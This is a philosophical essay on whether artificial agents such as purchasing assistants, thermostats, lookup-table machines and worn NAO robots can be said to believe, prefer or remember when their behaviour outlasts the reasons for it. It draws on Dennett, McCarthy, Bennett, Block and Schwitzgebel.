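# Memory, preference and belief in artificial agents whose behaviour outlasts its reasons

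## What it takes to have a belief, a preference or a memory

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. Artificial agents range from very simple ones, such as thermostats, to complicated ones, such as a language model that places orders for a company. Like people, they can keep doing something after the reason for doing it has disappeared, and it is then unclear how to describe them. We ordinarily explain an action by citing a belief and a desire. In an example from Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. When behaviour outlasts its reason, part of this explanation is missing.

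Suppose an assistant program buys parts for a small manufacturer. In spring a supplier delivers a batch of metal castings three weeks late, and half of them are cracked. The assistant makes a note of the delivery in its records and from then on orders from other firms, even at a slightly higher price. In autumn an administrator deletes the old records, including the note, but the assistant still orders elsewhere. One could say that the assistant remembers the delivery, that it believes the supplier is unreliable, or that it prefers the competitors. One could also say only that some number in the program is still low. One can choose between these descriptions without first settling whether the assistant feels anything.

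### Three ways of losing a reason

A reason for acting usually combines a fact with a goal, and the agent needs some grasp of both. In the example, the assistant has lost only the record of what happened. The castings did arrive cracked and the manufacturer still needs sound ones, so the avoidance may still be sensible.

Things are different if the fact no longer holds. Suppose the supplier gets a new owner and its next forty deliveries arrive intact and on time. An assistant that knows this and still avoids the firm is ignoring evidence, whereas one that doesn't know is only out of date. Or suppose the manufacturer no longer has the goal that the avoidance served, because it has stopped making anything from castings and now needs only packing paper, which the same supplier sells and which nobody minds receiving late. An assistant that still avoids the firm then pays extra without furthering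 any of its goals.

If the record is missing, it is doubtful that the assistant remembers. If the fact has changed, it is doubtful that the assistant has a belief in working order, and if the goal has been abandoned, that it wants what it seems to want. These losses also compound, because an agent that has lost the record does not know which fact to check and so is less likely to notice that the fact has changed.

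### Four accounts

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) stresses that belief need not involve reflection; for example, people believe that they have heads without thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about what must be true of a system for it to have such an attitude, and four answers dominate the literature.

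**Interpretationism** is the view that to have a belief or desire is to be a system whose behaviour is best interpreted by attributing it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The first works from its physical make-up. The second works from its design, as when people predict an alarm clock's behaviour without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third, the intentional stance, treats the system as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

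Dennett says the predictor should assume the system believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The predictor should then start with a list of basic desires, which for people includes survival, food and comfort, and add desires for whatever the system believes is good for it or is the best means to its other ends. The predictor should at first assume the system is perfectly rational, and assume less rationality if the system's behaviour requires it.

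On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense. He argues that observers can choose whether to use the strategy, but how well it would work is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can calculate from physics every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They would miss a real pattern if they failed to see that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order. The attribution must also add to what we know. Saying that a lectern "wants" to stay where it is predicts its behaviour correctly but teaches us nothing new.

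If the purchasing assistant believes that the supplier is unreliable, that belief has to predict more than the absence of orders. The assistant should also allow extra time when it has to use the firm, be cautious about a subsidiary that ships from the same factory, and be willing to order if somebody guarantees the delivery date. If it only skips that one name, a description of its design ("it skips this entry") predicts its behaviour just as well.

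**Dispositional accounts** identify belief with a pattern of tendencies. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a pair of definitions from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1984). An agent desires P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if its beliefs were true. It believes P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if P and its other beliefs were true. Each definition refers to the other state, so behaviour can determine belief and desire only in combination. The assistant's avoidance fits a belief that the supplier is unreliable, combined with a desire for punctual parts. It fits a belief that the supplier is fine, combined with an aversion to dealing with it, equally well. Behaviour in other circumstances distinguishes the two explanations. For example, punctuality does not matter for the packing paper order,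 so only the aversion would keep the assistant away from the supplier.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Eric Schwitzgebel holds a more generous version, which counts three kinds of disposition: behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal (dispositions to have conscious experiences). Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, for example, will refuse to wear them, think less of a friend's taste on seeing the friend in a pair, and feel revulsion at the sight. On his view, having a belief, like being an extravert, consists only in acting and reacting in the typical way, whatever the machinery inside. A system that shows only part of the pattern is an in-between case, for which neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is quite right.

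**Functionalism** is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, other states and behaviour. Mandelbaum and Ballarini divide the role of belief into input conditions, output conditions and conditions on how beliefs interact with other states. Beliefs typically arise from evidence, guide action towards what the agent desires, and serve as fixed points in further reasoning. Functionalists disagree about how to specify the role. The folk-psychological version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini associate with David Lewis, identifies beliefs and desires with the states that make true the platitudes everybody knows about them. Psychofunctionalism takes the role from an empirical theory of human cognition, which can be a much stricter test for a machine. People tend to feel discomfort when they meet evidence against what they believe. If that reaction is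 part of the role, an assistant without it has no beliefs, however well it does its job. Critics call this chauvinism because it requires all minds to share a peculiarity of human ones.

The assistant does fairly well on the folk-psychological version if it lacks only the record of the cause. The platitudes concern what *typically* causes a belief, so an agent can satisfy them without being able to retrieve the particular cause. The assistant does worse if it sees forty good deliveries and its behaviour doesn't change.

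**Representationalism** requires a system to have an internal representation with content and to use it in the right way. Jerry Fodor's version, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report it, requires states that can be true or false (or satisfied or unsatisfied), have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Applying it requires examining the assistant's internal states. A surviving line of text that reads "this firm delivers late" is a good candidate for a belief. A score of 0.2 in a ranking table is a weaker candidate, because it is not obvious what would make the score false.

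Other representationalists would take that obstacle seriously and look for an answer in the score's history. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two conditions on which naturalistic theories have converged. An internal state must carry information about a feature of the world, and the system must use that information in dealing with the feature. Neither condition is enough to explain error. If both flies and bees set off a certain state in a frog's brain, a purely causal theory implies that the state means "fly or bee", so the frog is never wrong. The usual repair is to say that the state means what it is *supposed* to respond to, as determined by the evolution or learning that shaped it. By that standard, the score could mean "delivers late" if a learning process had kept it because it tracked lateness.

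### Why lost reasons make trouble

Dennett's rules assign a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have. An agent whose behaviour has outlasted its reason often appears to have some that it ought not to have. Dennett allows for this, but he holds that any false belief needs "a special genealogy", which consists mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man believes something false because he believes, truly, that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever. Bizarre or harmful desires need special stories too.

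Anyone who watched the assistant in spring can easily explain its behaviour. Somebody who first meets it in autumn sees only a buyer that pays extra to avoid a sound firm, and could attribute this to a false belief, an odd desire or a software fault. Dennett lists memory deterioration among the sources of false belief, so a forgotten origin does not rule belief out. He also accepts that his rules yield no stable verdict in some damaged or conflicted cases, and holds that in those cases no fact settles exactly which beliefs and desires the system has. A stronger realist would insist that the fact exists but the interpreter cannot reach it. This disagreement matters little for a healthy adult, whose behaviour is rich enough to rule out most rival interpretations, but a good deal for a purchasing program with a narrow range of actions.

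Dispositionalists do not define a belief by how it arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes backward-looking causal relations (what produces a state) from forward-looking ones (what the state produces), and suggests that a dispositionalist is a functionalist who keeps only the forward-looking ones. Schwitzgebel says explicitly that causal history does not matter, except where the dispositions depend on it. The assistant can therefore lose the record and still have the belief, provided that it still acts, infers and answers as a believer would.

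The drawback of this simplicity is that it ignores how an agent acquired its tendencies. Suppose a second assistant never received a bad delivery, but an engineer mistyped a supplier code on the day it was installed and so gave it exactly the tendencies that the first one acquired. A dispositionalist has to credit both with the same beliefs and preferences, which is tolerable, since people too can hold the same opinion on very different grounds. A representationalist who ties content to learning history can tell them apart, because a state that learning shaped to track lateness may have a different function from one that a typing error produced, even if both have the same effects now.

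With memory the difference is hard to deny, because nobody would say the second assistant remembers a delivery that never took place. Of the three words, only "remember" seems to require a past, and one influential theory also requires an unbroken causal link from the original experience to the present recall. But the word covers more than recall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on memory contrasts conscious, personal memory with the non-conscious ways the past influences people, and counts habit memory and skill memory among the things philosophers want to understand. The first assistant retains an effect of the delivery, but whether that amounts to remembering depends on which kind of memory is in question and on what physically carried the effect forward.

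It is harder to tell whether an agent has a desire once its goal is gone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the most widely held theory ties desire to action, in the spirit of Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". But an agent can try to do something without wanting to. Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off, for no further purpose. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take up Chris Heathwood's distinction between a bare disposition to act and genuine attraction, which Heathwood drew to identify which desires matter for a person's wellbeing. On one interpretation, an agent is genuinely attracted to an action only if reasoning towards its basic goals led it to that action, which excludes rote habit. By that test, an assistant that avoids the supplier when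 buying packing paper has a habit. On Stalnaker's definition, it might still have a desire to avoid that firm. These conclusions conflict only if "want" must have a single sense.

Grace Helton has argued that a state that cannot change in response to evidence is not a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, set out her argument in two premises. The first is that anyone who has a belief is obliged to change it when faced with strong counter-evidence. The second is that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. If both premises are true, an agent's avoidance of something does not express a belief if no evidence could change it, however the avoidance began. For machines, the first premise is more open to doubt than the second, because it assumes that machines have obligations at all. A functionalist can reach a similar conclusion without that assumption, by treating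 responsiveness to evidence as part of belief's causal role.

### Belief with an asterisk

All four accounts have versions that do not mention consciousness, and those versions are the relevant ones for explaining and predicting behaviour. Schwitzgebel calls belief in this sense "belief*" to distinguish it from belief proper. A system believes* something, whether or not it has conscious experience, if it has the right behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive dispositions that can be explained in terms of further behaviour.

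Schwitzgebel lists what having a belief* that P would involve for a language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text will continue. The model would have to assert P consistently when asked, bring P up where it is relevant to something else, and rarely deny P or profess ignorance of it. It would also have to draw the obvious consequences of P when they matter. These tendencies would have to stay fairly stable until new evidence against P turned up. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then reasoned its way to the correct answer, cobalt, in the same reply. He concluded that the models of the time mostly lacked beliefs* on such matters, though they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. Newer models have long since replaced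 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so his list of conditions will stay useful longer than his conclusion about the models of that time.

His other example is a nursing robot that left the pills in a drawer yesterday. Someone moves them overnight. In the morning the robot goes to the old drawer, tells people that the pills are there, and asks whether somebody has moved them when it finds the drawer empty. Saying that the robot believes* the pills are in the drawer explains all of this behaviour. The robot is also acting on a fact that no longer holds, but this is an easy case because it corrects itself as soon as it looks.

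An obvious objection is that this is too little to count as belief. Schwitzgebel himself partly sympathises. People care what their friends believe partly because they care about their friends' inner lives, and he holds that a system with no experience could at best be an in-between believer. Declan Smithies goes further and identifies believing with a disposition to feel conviction, so a machine that felt nothing would have no beliefs. On the other side, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that if intelligent aliens made contact, people could plausibly learn what the aliens believed and wanted while still unsure whether the aliens were conscious.

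The alien case shows that attributions based on behavioural evidence can explain what an agent does. It does not show that belief without consciousness is the same thing people have, and a defender of the thin notion of belief need not claim that it is. The thin notion is enough for predicting whether the robot will go to the left-hand or right-hand drawer, but it may leave out much of what matters to whether the robot is owed an apology for the confusion.

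### How the accounts apply to language models

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the accounts to *language agents*, which consist of a language model inside a larger program that stores observations, goals and plans as text. Their main example is a simulated town, built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in 2023, in which one such agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into its plan. Interpretationists can hardly make sense of these conversations without attributing the goal to the agent. Representationalists can point to the goal in the agent's file, which contains English sentences that are true or false and that guide its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires according to most of the leading theories, with psychofunctionalism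 and the theories that require consciousness as possible exceptions.

Their proposal has an awkward consequence when reasons are lost. If believing P is having a sentence that expresses P in the file, then deleting the sentence deletes the belief, and in the autumn the purchasing assistant stopped believing anything about its spring delivery. However, a general conclusion may have outlived the record it came from. Park's agents periodically drew generalisations from their observations and stored these as separate entries. If the assistant had done the same, "this supplier is unreliable" could remain in the file after the record of the cracked castings was deleted, and it would still count as a belief even though its grounds were gone. If no such sentence remains, the assistant's avoidance of the supplier must come from somewhere else, and a theory that places beliefs in the text file cannot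 explain it by a belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They find strong evidence that language models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire also require. The models' outputs change with small changes in wording. Agents built on the models get their goals from a user's instructions, and many start each session with no record of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies to the charge of instability. Each conversation may involve a different agent with its own short-lived beliefs and desires, or a single steady goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behaviour. Others suspect that the model is only playing a character. The lack of records between sessions is a feature of particular products, and does not apply to a purchasing assistant that keeps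 records from month to month.

Sceptics have tried to discredit all such attributions at once. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two of their strategies. One, the *robustness strategy*, is to argue from a model's failures. If the model really had an ability, it would succeed at every task for which that ability is enough. It fails at some of them, so its successes probably have another explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure counts against an ability only if lacking the ability is the best explanation for the failure. Models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive text in chunks and have no direct access to the letters, which is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. People make systematic mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although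 the Ark was Noah's.

The *etiological strategy* appeals to causal history, so it bears directly on lost reasons. In one form, the argument is that talk of beliefs is superfluous because the model's training or arithmetic already explains its output. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the debunking one is better. Human behaviour also has a neurophysiological explanation, yet few people conclude that humans have no beliefs. Besides, "it is just predicting the next word" fits any output, so it can't be used to predict which one the model will produce. In the other form, the argument is that the model has the wrong kind of history for a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues say the sceptic must show that the missing history is necessary.

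Grzankowski and colleagues' reply to the charge of superfluity is convincing against sweeping debunking explanations but much weaker against specific ones. The explanation "a blocklist entry survived the clear-out" lets us predict exactly that the assistant will pass over the one name, accept the subsidiary and ignore any guarantee. If those predictions come true, the debunking explanation succeeds by the standard of informativeness that Grzankowski and colleagues chose. Debunking therefore sometimes succeeds when reasons have been lost, but this has to be shown case by case.

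Grzankowski and colleagues defend the modest view that one may ascribe undemanding states such as belief and desire to language models, but should be far more careful with consciousness. A critic may object that this is trivial, since it says only that models satisfy a definition chosen for the purpose, or that the definition is false of human belief. They reply that even if Fodor's account leaves out much of human belief, it picks out a leaner state, "F-belief", that is real and genuinely mental. The state does seem to be real, but the sceptic disputes that it is genuinely mental, and the reply offers little to change the sceptic's mind.

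### Weights, context and fine-tuning

Past events can affect a language model in several ways even after a record of them is deleted. Millière and Buckner explain the basic parts. A model is a network of simple units whose connections each have a numerical *weight*, and the weights together determine how it responds. Training adjusts the weights little by little, first on an enormous body of text, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which developers use to turn a general text predictor into something that converses and follows instructions. The *context* is the text available to the model when it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any notes that the surrounding program has fetched.

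Any of these could explain why the purchasing assistant still avoids the supplier. It may have used the note to rank suppliers before the note was deleted, and that ranking may still be part of its context every morning. An administrator could then find the line and delete it. Its developers may instead have fine-tuned it on a summer's worth of its own orders, none of which went to the supplier. The tendency would then be spread across many weights, and there might be no sentence about the firm anywhere. Or the assistant may have picked up complaints about the firm from web pages in its original training data, in which case neither the spring delivery nor the deleted note was the reason.

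The route also affects how the assistant can respond to news. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish standing representations, which are stored in the weights, from occurrent ones, which arise as the network processes a particular text. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but a model can still take account of what is in its context. This is their reply to anyone who concludes from Helton's argument that language models have no beliefs. What a model learns from its context does not carry over by itself to other conversations. A fine-tuned assistant that is told on Monday that the supplier has a new owner can therefore order from it that afternoon, then avoid it again on Tuesday in a new session with no note of the news.

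## The thermostat: how little is enough for a belief

A purchasing assistant can carry its past in its notes, in a ranking or in its weights, so it is hard to say which part would hold a belief. A thermostat has so few states that one can list them all and ask whether each counts as a belief. The computer scientist John McCarthy did this in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) and concluded that a simple thermostat can have exactly three beliefs. He meant this partly to provoke people who thought talk of machine beliefs was just sloppy.

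### McCarthy's criteria

For McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* if the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is *useful* if it helps somebody understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He considers it legitimate to say that a thermostat has beliefs, but not very useful, because people understand thermostats without it. Ascribing beliefs is more useful for machines that people only partly understand.

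Ascribing beliefs to a program can help even when someone has its complete text. The text does not show the program's current state, and simulating the program together with its surroundings may be a billion times too slow. McCarthy's example is a shared computer that refuses to run one user's program. Perhaps the system believes that the user has just had a turn, or that the user's quota is exhausted. A repairer can test these guesses while knowing little about the system's internal workings.

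To make the idea precise, McCarthy introduces a predicate B(s,p), which is true if the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. The observer chooses the language of the sentences, and nothing like a sentence need exist inside the machine. Since anyone can write down a silly predicate of this kind, McCarthy adds criteria for a good one:

- The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and include the obvious consequences of some of the others.
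- They should change in a reasonable way, through observation, messages or inference from earlier beliefs.
- Some of them should express goals, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve those goals. The more of its behaviour this explains, the better.
- The predicate should be economical. If a smaller set of beliefs explains the same outputs and changes of state as a larger one, the smaller set is better.

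Economy rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone that never changes or does anything, because there is nothing for the beliefs to explain.

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature and on when it is a degree below. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no belief to it about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. The thermostat doesn't have to understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence that expresses its belief belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. McCarthy admits that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat has only a modest intellectual benefit, but the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, however they measure temperature.

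### One bit of history

Suppose the switching points are 19 and 21 degrees and the room is now at 20. The heating is on if the room was at 19 more recently than at 21, and off otherwise. McCarthy's thermostat believes "The room is OK" in both cases, so its beliefs cannot explain the difference. The heating differs because the furnace switch stays where the last message put it.

This is about the smallest possible example of behaviour that outlasts its reason. The heating came on because the room was too cold, and it continues even though the room is no longer too cold and the ascribed goal has been met. Engineers have a good reason for building thermostats this way, since with a single switching point the furnace would keep turning on and off. But none of the thermostat's three beliefs expresses that reason.

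To see exactly where the history is, treat the thermostat and the switch as one machine. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, describe an agent by two rules: its present state determines its action, and its present state together with its next sensor reading determines its next state. For the heating, the second rule is:

- if the reading is 19 or lower, the next state is *on*;
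- if the reading is 21 or higher, the next state is *off*;
- if the reading is in between, the next state is the same as the present one.

The past makes a difference only in the last line. In any machine of this kind, the past can affect behaviour only through the present state, which here is a single bit. The bit is a memory trace in the minimal sense that an event caused it, and it lasts and affects what happens later.

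It is less clear that the bit is *about* that event. The *on* state could mean "the room was at 19 more recently than at 21", which concerns the past, or "heat until 21", which concerns the future. The theorem by Virgo and colleagues gives a reading that concerns only the present. An observer first decides which combinations of machine state and surroundings count as success, then finds a set of successful combinations, R, that the whole system never leaves once inside. In each state, the machine "believes" that its surroundings are in one of the conditions that R pairs with that state. Virgo and colleagues show that beliefs ascribed this way always change consistently with the machine's actions and sensor readings.

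Suppose success means keeping the room between 18 and 22 degrees, and the temperature never overshoots a switching point by more than a degree. The heating is on only below 21 and off only above 19. So the *on* state is the belief that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees, and the *off* state is the belief that it is between 19 and 22. Virgo and colleagues also allow an agent to forget information it doesn't need. For example, when the thermometer reads exactly 20 while the heating is on, the *on* state retains only that the room is below 21.

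All these readings predict the same behaviour from the furnace, so nothing in that behaviour requires a belief about the past. The bit is a trace of the crossing, but there is no good case for calling it a memory. To have a memory of the crossing, the machine would have to use the bit as a record, for example by reporting that the house got cold overnight, or by working out how fast the house loses heat and revising the figure on learning that a window had been open. It would also have to tell one crossing from another, but the bit is the same whether the room reached 19 degrees ten minutes ago or yesterday, and the next crossing at 21 erases it. Finally, the record would have to be capable of being wrong. If someone turns the switch on by hand at 20 degrees, the heating runs just as it would after a cold spell, and nothing in the machine makes this a false memory of a cold spell.

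### Cut wires and a stuck valve

McCarthy also considers a thermostat after somebody has cut its wires to the furnace. When the room gets cold, the thermostat enters its "too cold" state, but the furnace doesn't start. He would still say that the thermostat knows the room is too cold, because this helps a repairer see that the sensor is working and the fault must lie further along. He justifies this by distinguishing a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. In a broken control system, the "too cold" state still has the function of turning on the furnace, even though it can't do so.

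A disconnected thermostat is awkward for a simple dispositional account, since it is no longer disposed to heat the room. The philosopher Ned Block draws a helpful distinction in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A *disposition* links inputs directly to outputs, whereas a *capacity* links them only when certain internal conditions hold, such as working muscles. A paralysed person keeps the capacity to answer a question sensibly. Similarly, the thermostat keeps the capacity to heat the room, since it would do so if someone reconnected the wires.

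With the wires cut, the cold still produces the state, but the state no longer produces heat. When a reason is lost, the opposite happens, and the behaviour continues after what produced it has gone. This happened in McCarthy's own house, where it was too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was too cold. Both guesses were wrong. The controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

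The water kept flowing through the stuck valve, although no belief or desire in the system favoured this. Persistence alone is therefore no evidence of a belief that supports the behaviour. A more informative test is whether the behaviour still depends on anything the system detects. The heating that runs at 20 degrees will stop at 21, but the water would have kept flowing through the stuck valve at any temperature. Outcome devaluation, in which a reward is made worthless after training, is a similar test for desires.

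### The lectern and the enriched thermostat

Persistence is not enough for a desire. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that could be said to believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there. He rejects this ascription because people choose the belief and desire to fit what they already know the lectern will do, which is nothing. Virgo and colleagues make a similar point with a doorstop. Their theorem applies to it, but it has only one state, so the belief they ascribe to it stays the same whatever happens around it. They call such an interpretation trivial. A thermostat is a better candidate for belief than a doorstop because its state changes with the room.

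Dennett worries that it is unclear what a thermostat's states are about. For the sake of argument, he grants it about half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler, but it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its state concerns this particular boiler only because it happens to be wired to it. Strictly, then, the thermostat believes only that some A is too F, and that it should do K if it wants A to be less F.

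Dennett then connects the thermostat to more of the world by giving it an eye to see people shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, the device would work in fewer other settings. Somebody could move the original thermostat to a water tank without changing its internal workings, but the enriched one would detect the change and respond to it. Eventually only one interpretation of its states works in practice, though others remain possible in principle. Dennett sees no "magic moment" between the thermostat and a human being when real representation begins.

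McCarthy also points out that a very short coded message can have several quite different solutions, whereas a long one almost never does. A thermostat has only three states, so, like a very short message, it may have several quite different interpretations.

The number of connections also matters when an agent loses one of them. If the enriched thermostat's thermometer breaks, its eye and ear still tie its "too cold" state to the cold. The simple thermostat has only one connection to the temperature, and without it nothing in its present surroundings makes its state about temperature. Similarly, a low score for a supplier is more plausibly a belief about late deliveries if the program also uses the score to plan stock levels and adjusts it when goods arrive on time. If the score only removes one name from a list, almost any interpretation will fit.

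### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of Dennett's approach but objects to counting thermostats as having beliefs. He points out that chemical and mechanical explanations are generally deeper and more precise than explanations by belief and desire, so we need a reason to use the latter. His *unity condition* gives that reason: they bring together cases that a mechanical explanation would leave unrelated.

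He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one movement cover every case, so crediting it with a belief about food adds nothing. Another animal finds food by smell on one occasion and by sound on another, and gets it by running, swimming or climbing. The situations share only that the animal can do something in them to get food, and the movements share only that they tend to get it. If we credit this animal with wanting food, we can predict that it will go after a rabbit "somehow", a prediction that no single mechanism supports.

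The thermostat is like the animal with the tentacles. Bennett concedes that it shows the "bare skeleton" of belief and desire, because it does something that brings about a particular result. He also accepts that explaining behaviour by belief and desire can be more or less legitimate. But for some things it isn't legitimate at all, and he thinks thermostats are among them.

Bennett's condition also explains why it is so hard to say when a thermostat is mistaken. If someone holds a lit match under one in a cold room, it turns the heating off. It might be wrong about the room, or right about the air next to its sensor. With an animal, Bennett would look at the rest of its behaviour. If it snaps at a windblown piece of bark, but ignores every other chance to eat bark and catches flies in other ways too, it probably mistook the bark for a fly. A thermostat has no other behaviour that could settle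 the question. Bennett holds that talk of belief adds nothing when a system can be neither mistaken nor ignorant.

A defender of the thermostat can reply, with McCarthy, that thermostats with different mechanisms all turn on the heat when they "believe" that the room is too cold, so the belief does unify something. But it unifies different devices, whereas Bennett asks what unifies the behaviour of a single device. The description "a thermostat set to 20 degrees" also predicts the behaviour of all of them equally well. Bennett seems right about the simple thermostat. His disagreement with Dennett largely disappears for the enriched one, which learns about the cold in several ways and can respond by buying fuel or dealing with draughts.

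The condition also helps with agents whose reasons are gone. If such an agent only repeats one response to one cue, the mechanism explains everything, but if it achieves the same result in varied ways and on varied evidence, a belief or desire explains more. Bennett adds that an observer needs grounds for expecting the pattern to continue in new cases, since otherwise it might be a coincidence. Evolution or the individual's ability to learn can provide those grounds. The observer can work out what an animal believes without knowing this history. Somebody who first meets an agent long after its reason has disappeared can therefore still ascribe a belief to it, but should be more confident of predictions about new situations if the agent is known to learn.

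### Block's table of replies

Bennett objects that the thermostat's behaviour is too uniform. Block describes a machine whose behaviour is as varied as anyone could want but which, he argues, has no intelligence. He uses it to challenge the idea that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. This idea is a refined version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

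The number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Programmers could pick out the ones in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and store them in a machine. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The credit for any clever pun it makes belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

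Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. His example is also a problem for accounts that define belief by behaviour. The machine would assert that Paris is the capital of France, bring it up where relevant and draw the obvious conclusions, as Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* require. The machine is also an extreme case of lost reasons, because the programmers had a reason for every reply but stored only the replies.

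One response is that nobody could build such a machine. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that an hour's conversation would need a branching table with about 10^17,500 points. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation the machine could handle, assuming 200 spoken words a minute and five bits of information per word. That is about 17 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the size of the table by roughly 100,000. Even if it stored one bit in every Planck volume, which is vastly smaller than an atom, the machine would run out of storage after about 27 seconds. With a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density, it would last less than six seconds. Shieber concludes that the machine could never pass anything worth calling a Turing test,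 and that the objection to the test fails.

Block anticipated this reply. His answer was that a single logically possible exception is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as a capacity for sensible behaviour. That seems right, but behaviour is still good evidence of intelligence, because in the actual world a system that converses sensibly for an hour cannot be doing it with a complete table. Dennett argues similarly that, because complexity explodes as a system's abilities grow, a finite brain must have some compact and flexible way of representing things, even if its behaviour alone doesn't reveal what that way is.

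McDermott rejects the claim that the table is obviously mindless. Suppose cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by working out its answers in advance, and an automatic procedure could in principle do this for every possible conversation. The result would be Block's table, as an optimised version of the original program. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original with mental states should credit the optimised version with them too. But this assumes that the optimisation preserves mental states as well as outputs, which Block denies. McDermott does show that calling something a table does not by itself settle whether it has a mind.

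The machine also retains more of the past than the thermostat does. Its current position in a table of 10^17,500 points carries about 58,000 bits of history, compared with one bit for the heating. In one of McDermott's examples, the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. The machine can answer correctly because it has reached a branch on which every later reply takes the name into account, but it uses the name only to find its next line.

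Recent work tries to define what the table lacks. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that, for a table of *m* entries of *b* bits each, equals log₂ *m* divided by *mb*. Each new entry adds *b* bits of storage but hardly increases the logarithm, so the score approaches zero as the table grows, however convincing the replies. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) bases understanding on a compressed description that captures stable regularities, and argues that one agent can combine real understanding with some memorisation.

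A practical way to find such pockets is to try cases that nobody could have stored. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 has no answer to a problem involving 13. For a purchasing program that avoids a supplier, the equivalent test is a new firm with the same factory and delivery record. A program that has stored only the old supplier's name will order from the new firm.

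## A robot that limps after its log is deleted

A purchasing program that has stored only a supplier's name keeps that name in its data, where an engineer can find it. A robot can also carry its past in its body. *Rilkean Memories and the Self of a Robot* (Chella, 2019) describes two NAO robots, small humanoids that Chella's laboratory at the University of Palermo has had since 2010. When new, they had the same body and software and did the same tasks in the same way. Over the years, researchers used them for different projects, and their motors wore unevenly and their bodies took bumps.

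A software fault once drove one of the robots into a wall and damaged the joint that controls its left leg. Its planning software now works out movements that use that leg as little as possible. The other robot's left leg works, but its right arm is damaged, so its planner uses that arm as little as possible. When the two robots get the same job, they now do it differently.

Each robot also has a log file, a record of what has happened to it. While the file exists, the software can trace the bad joint to the collision. If somebody deletes the file, the software can still detect that the joint is faulty but cannot find out why. Chella says the robot's peculiar walk is then the only memory of the collision.

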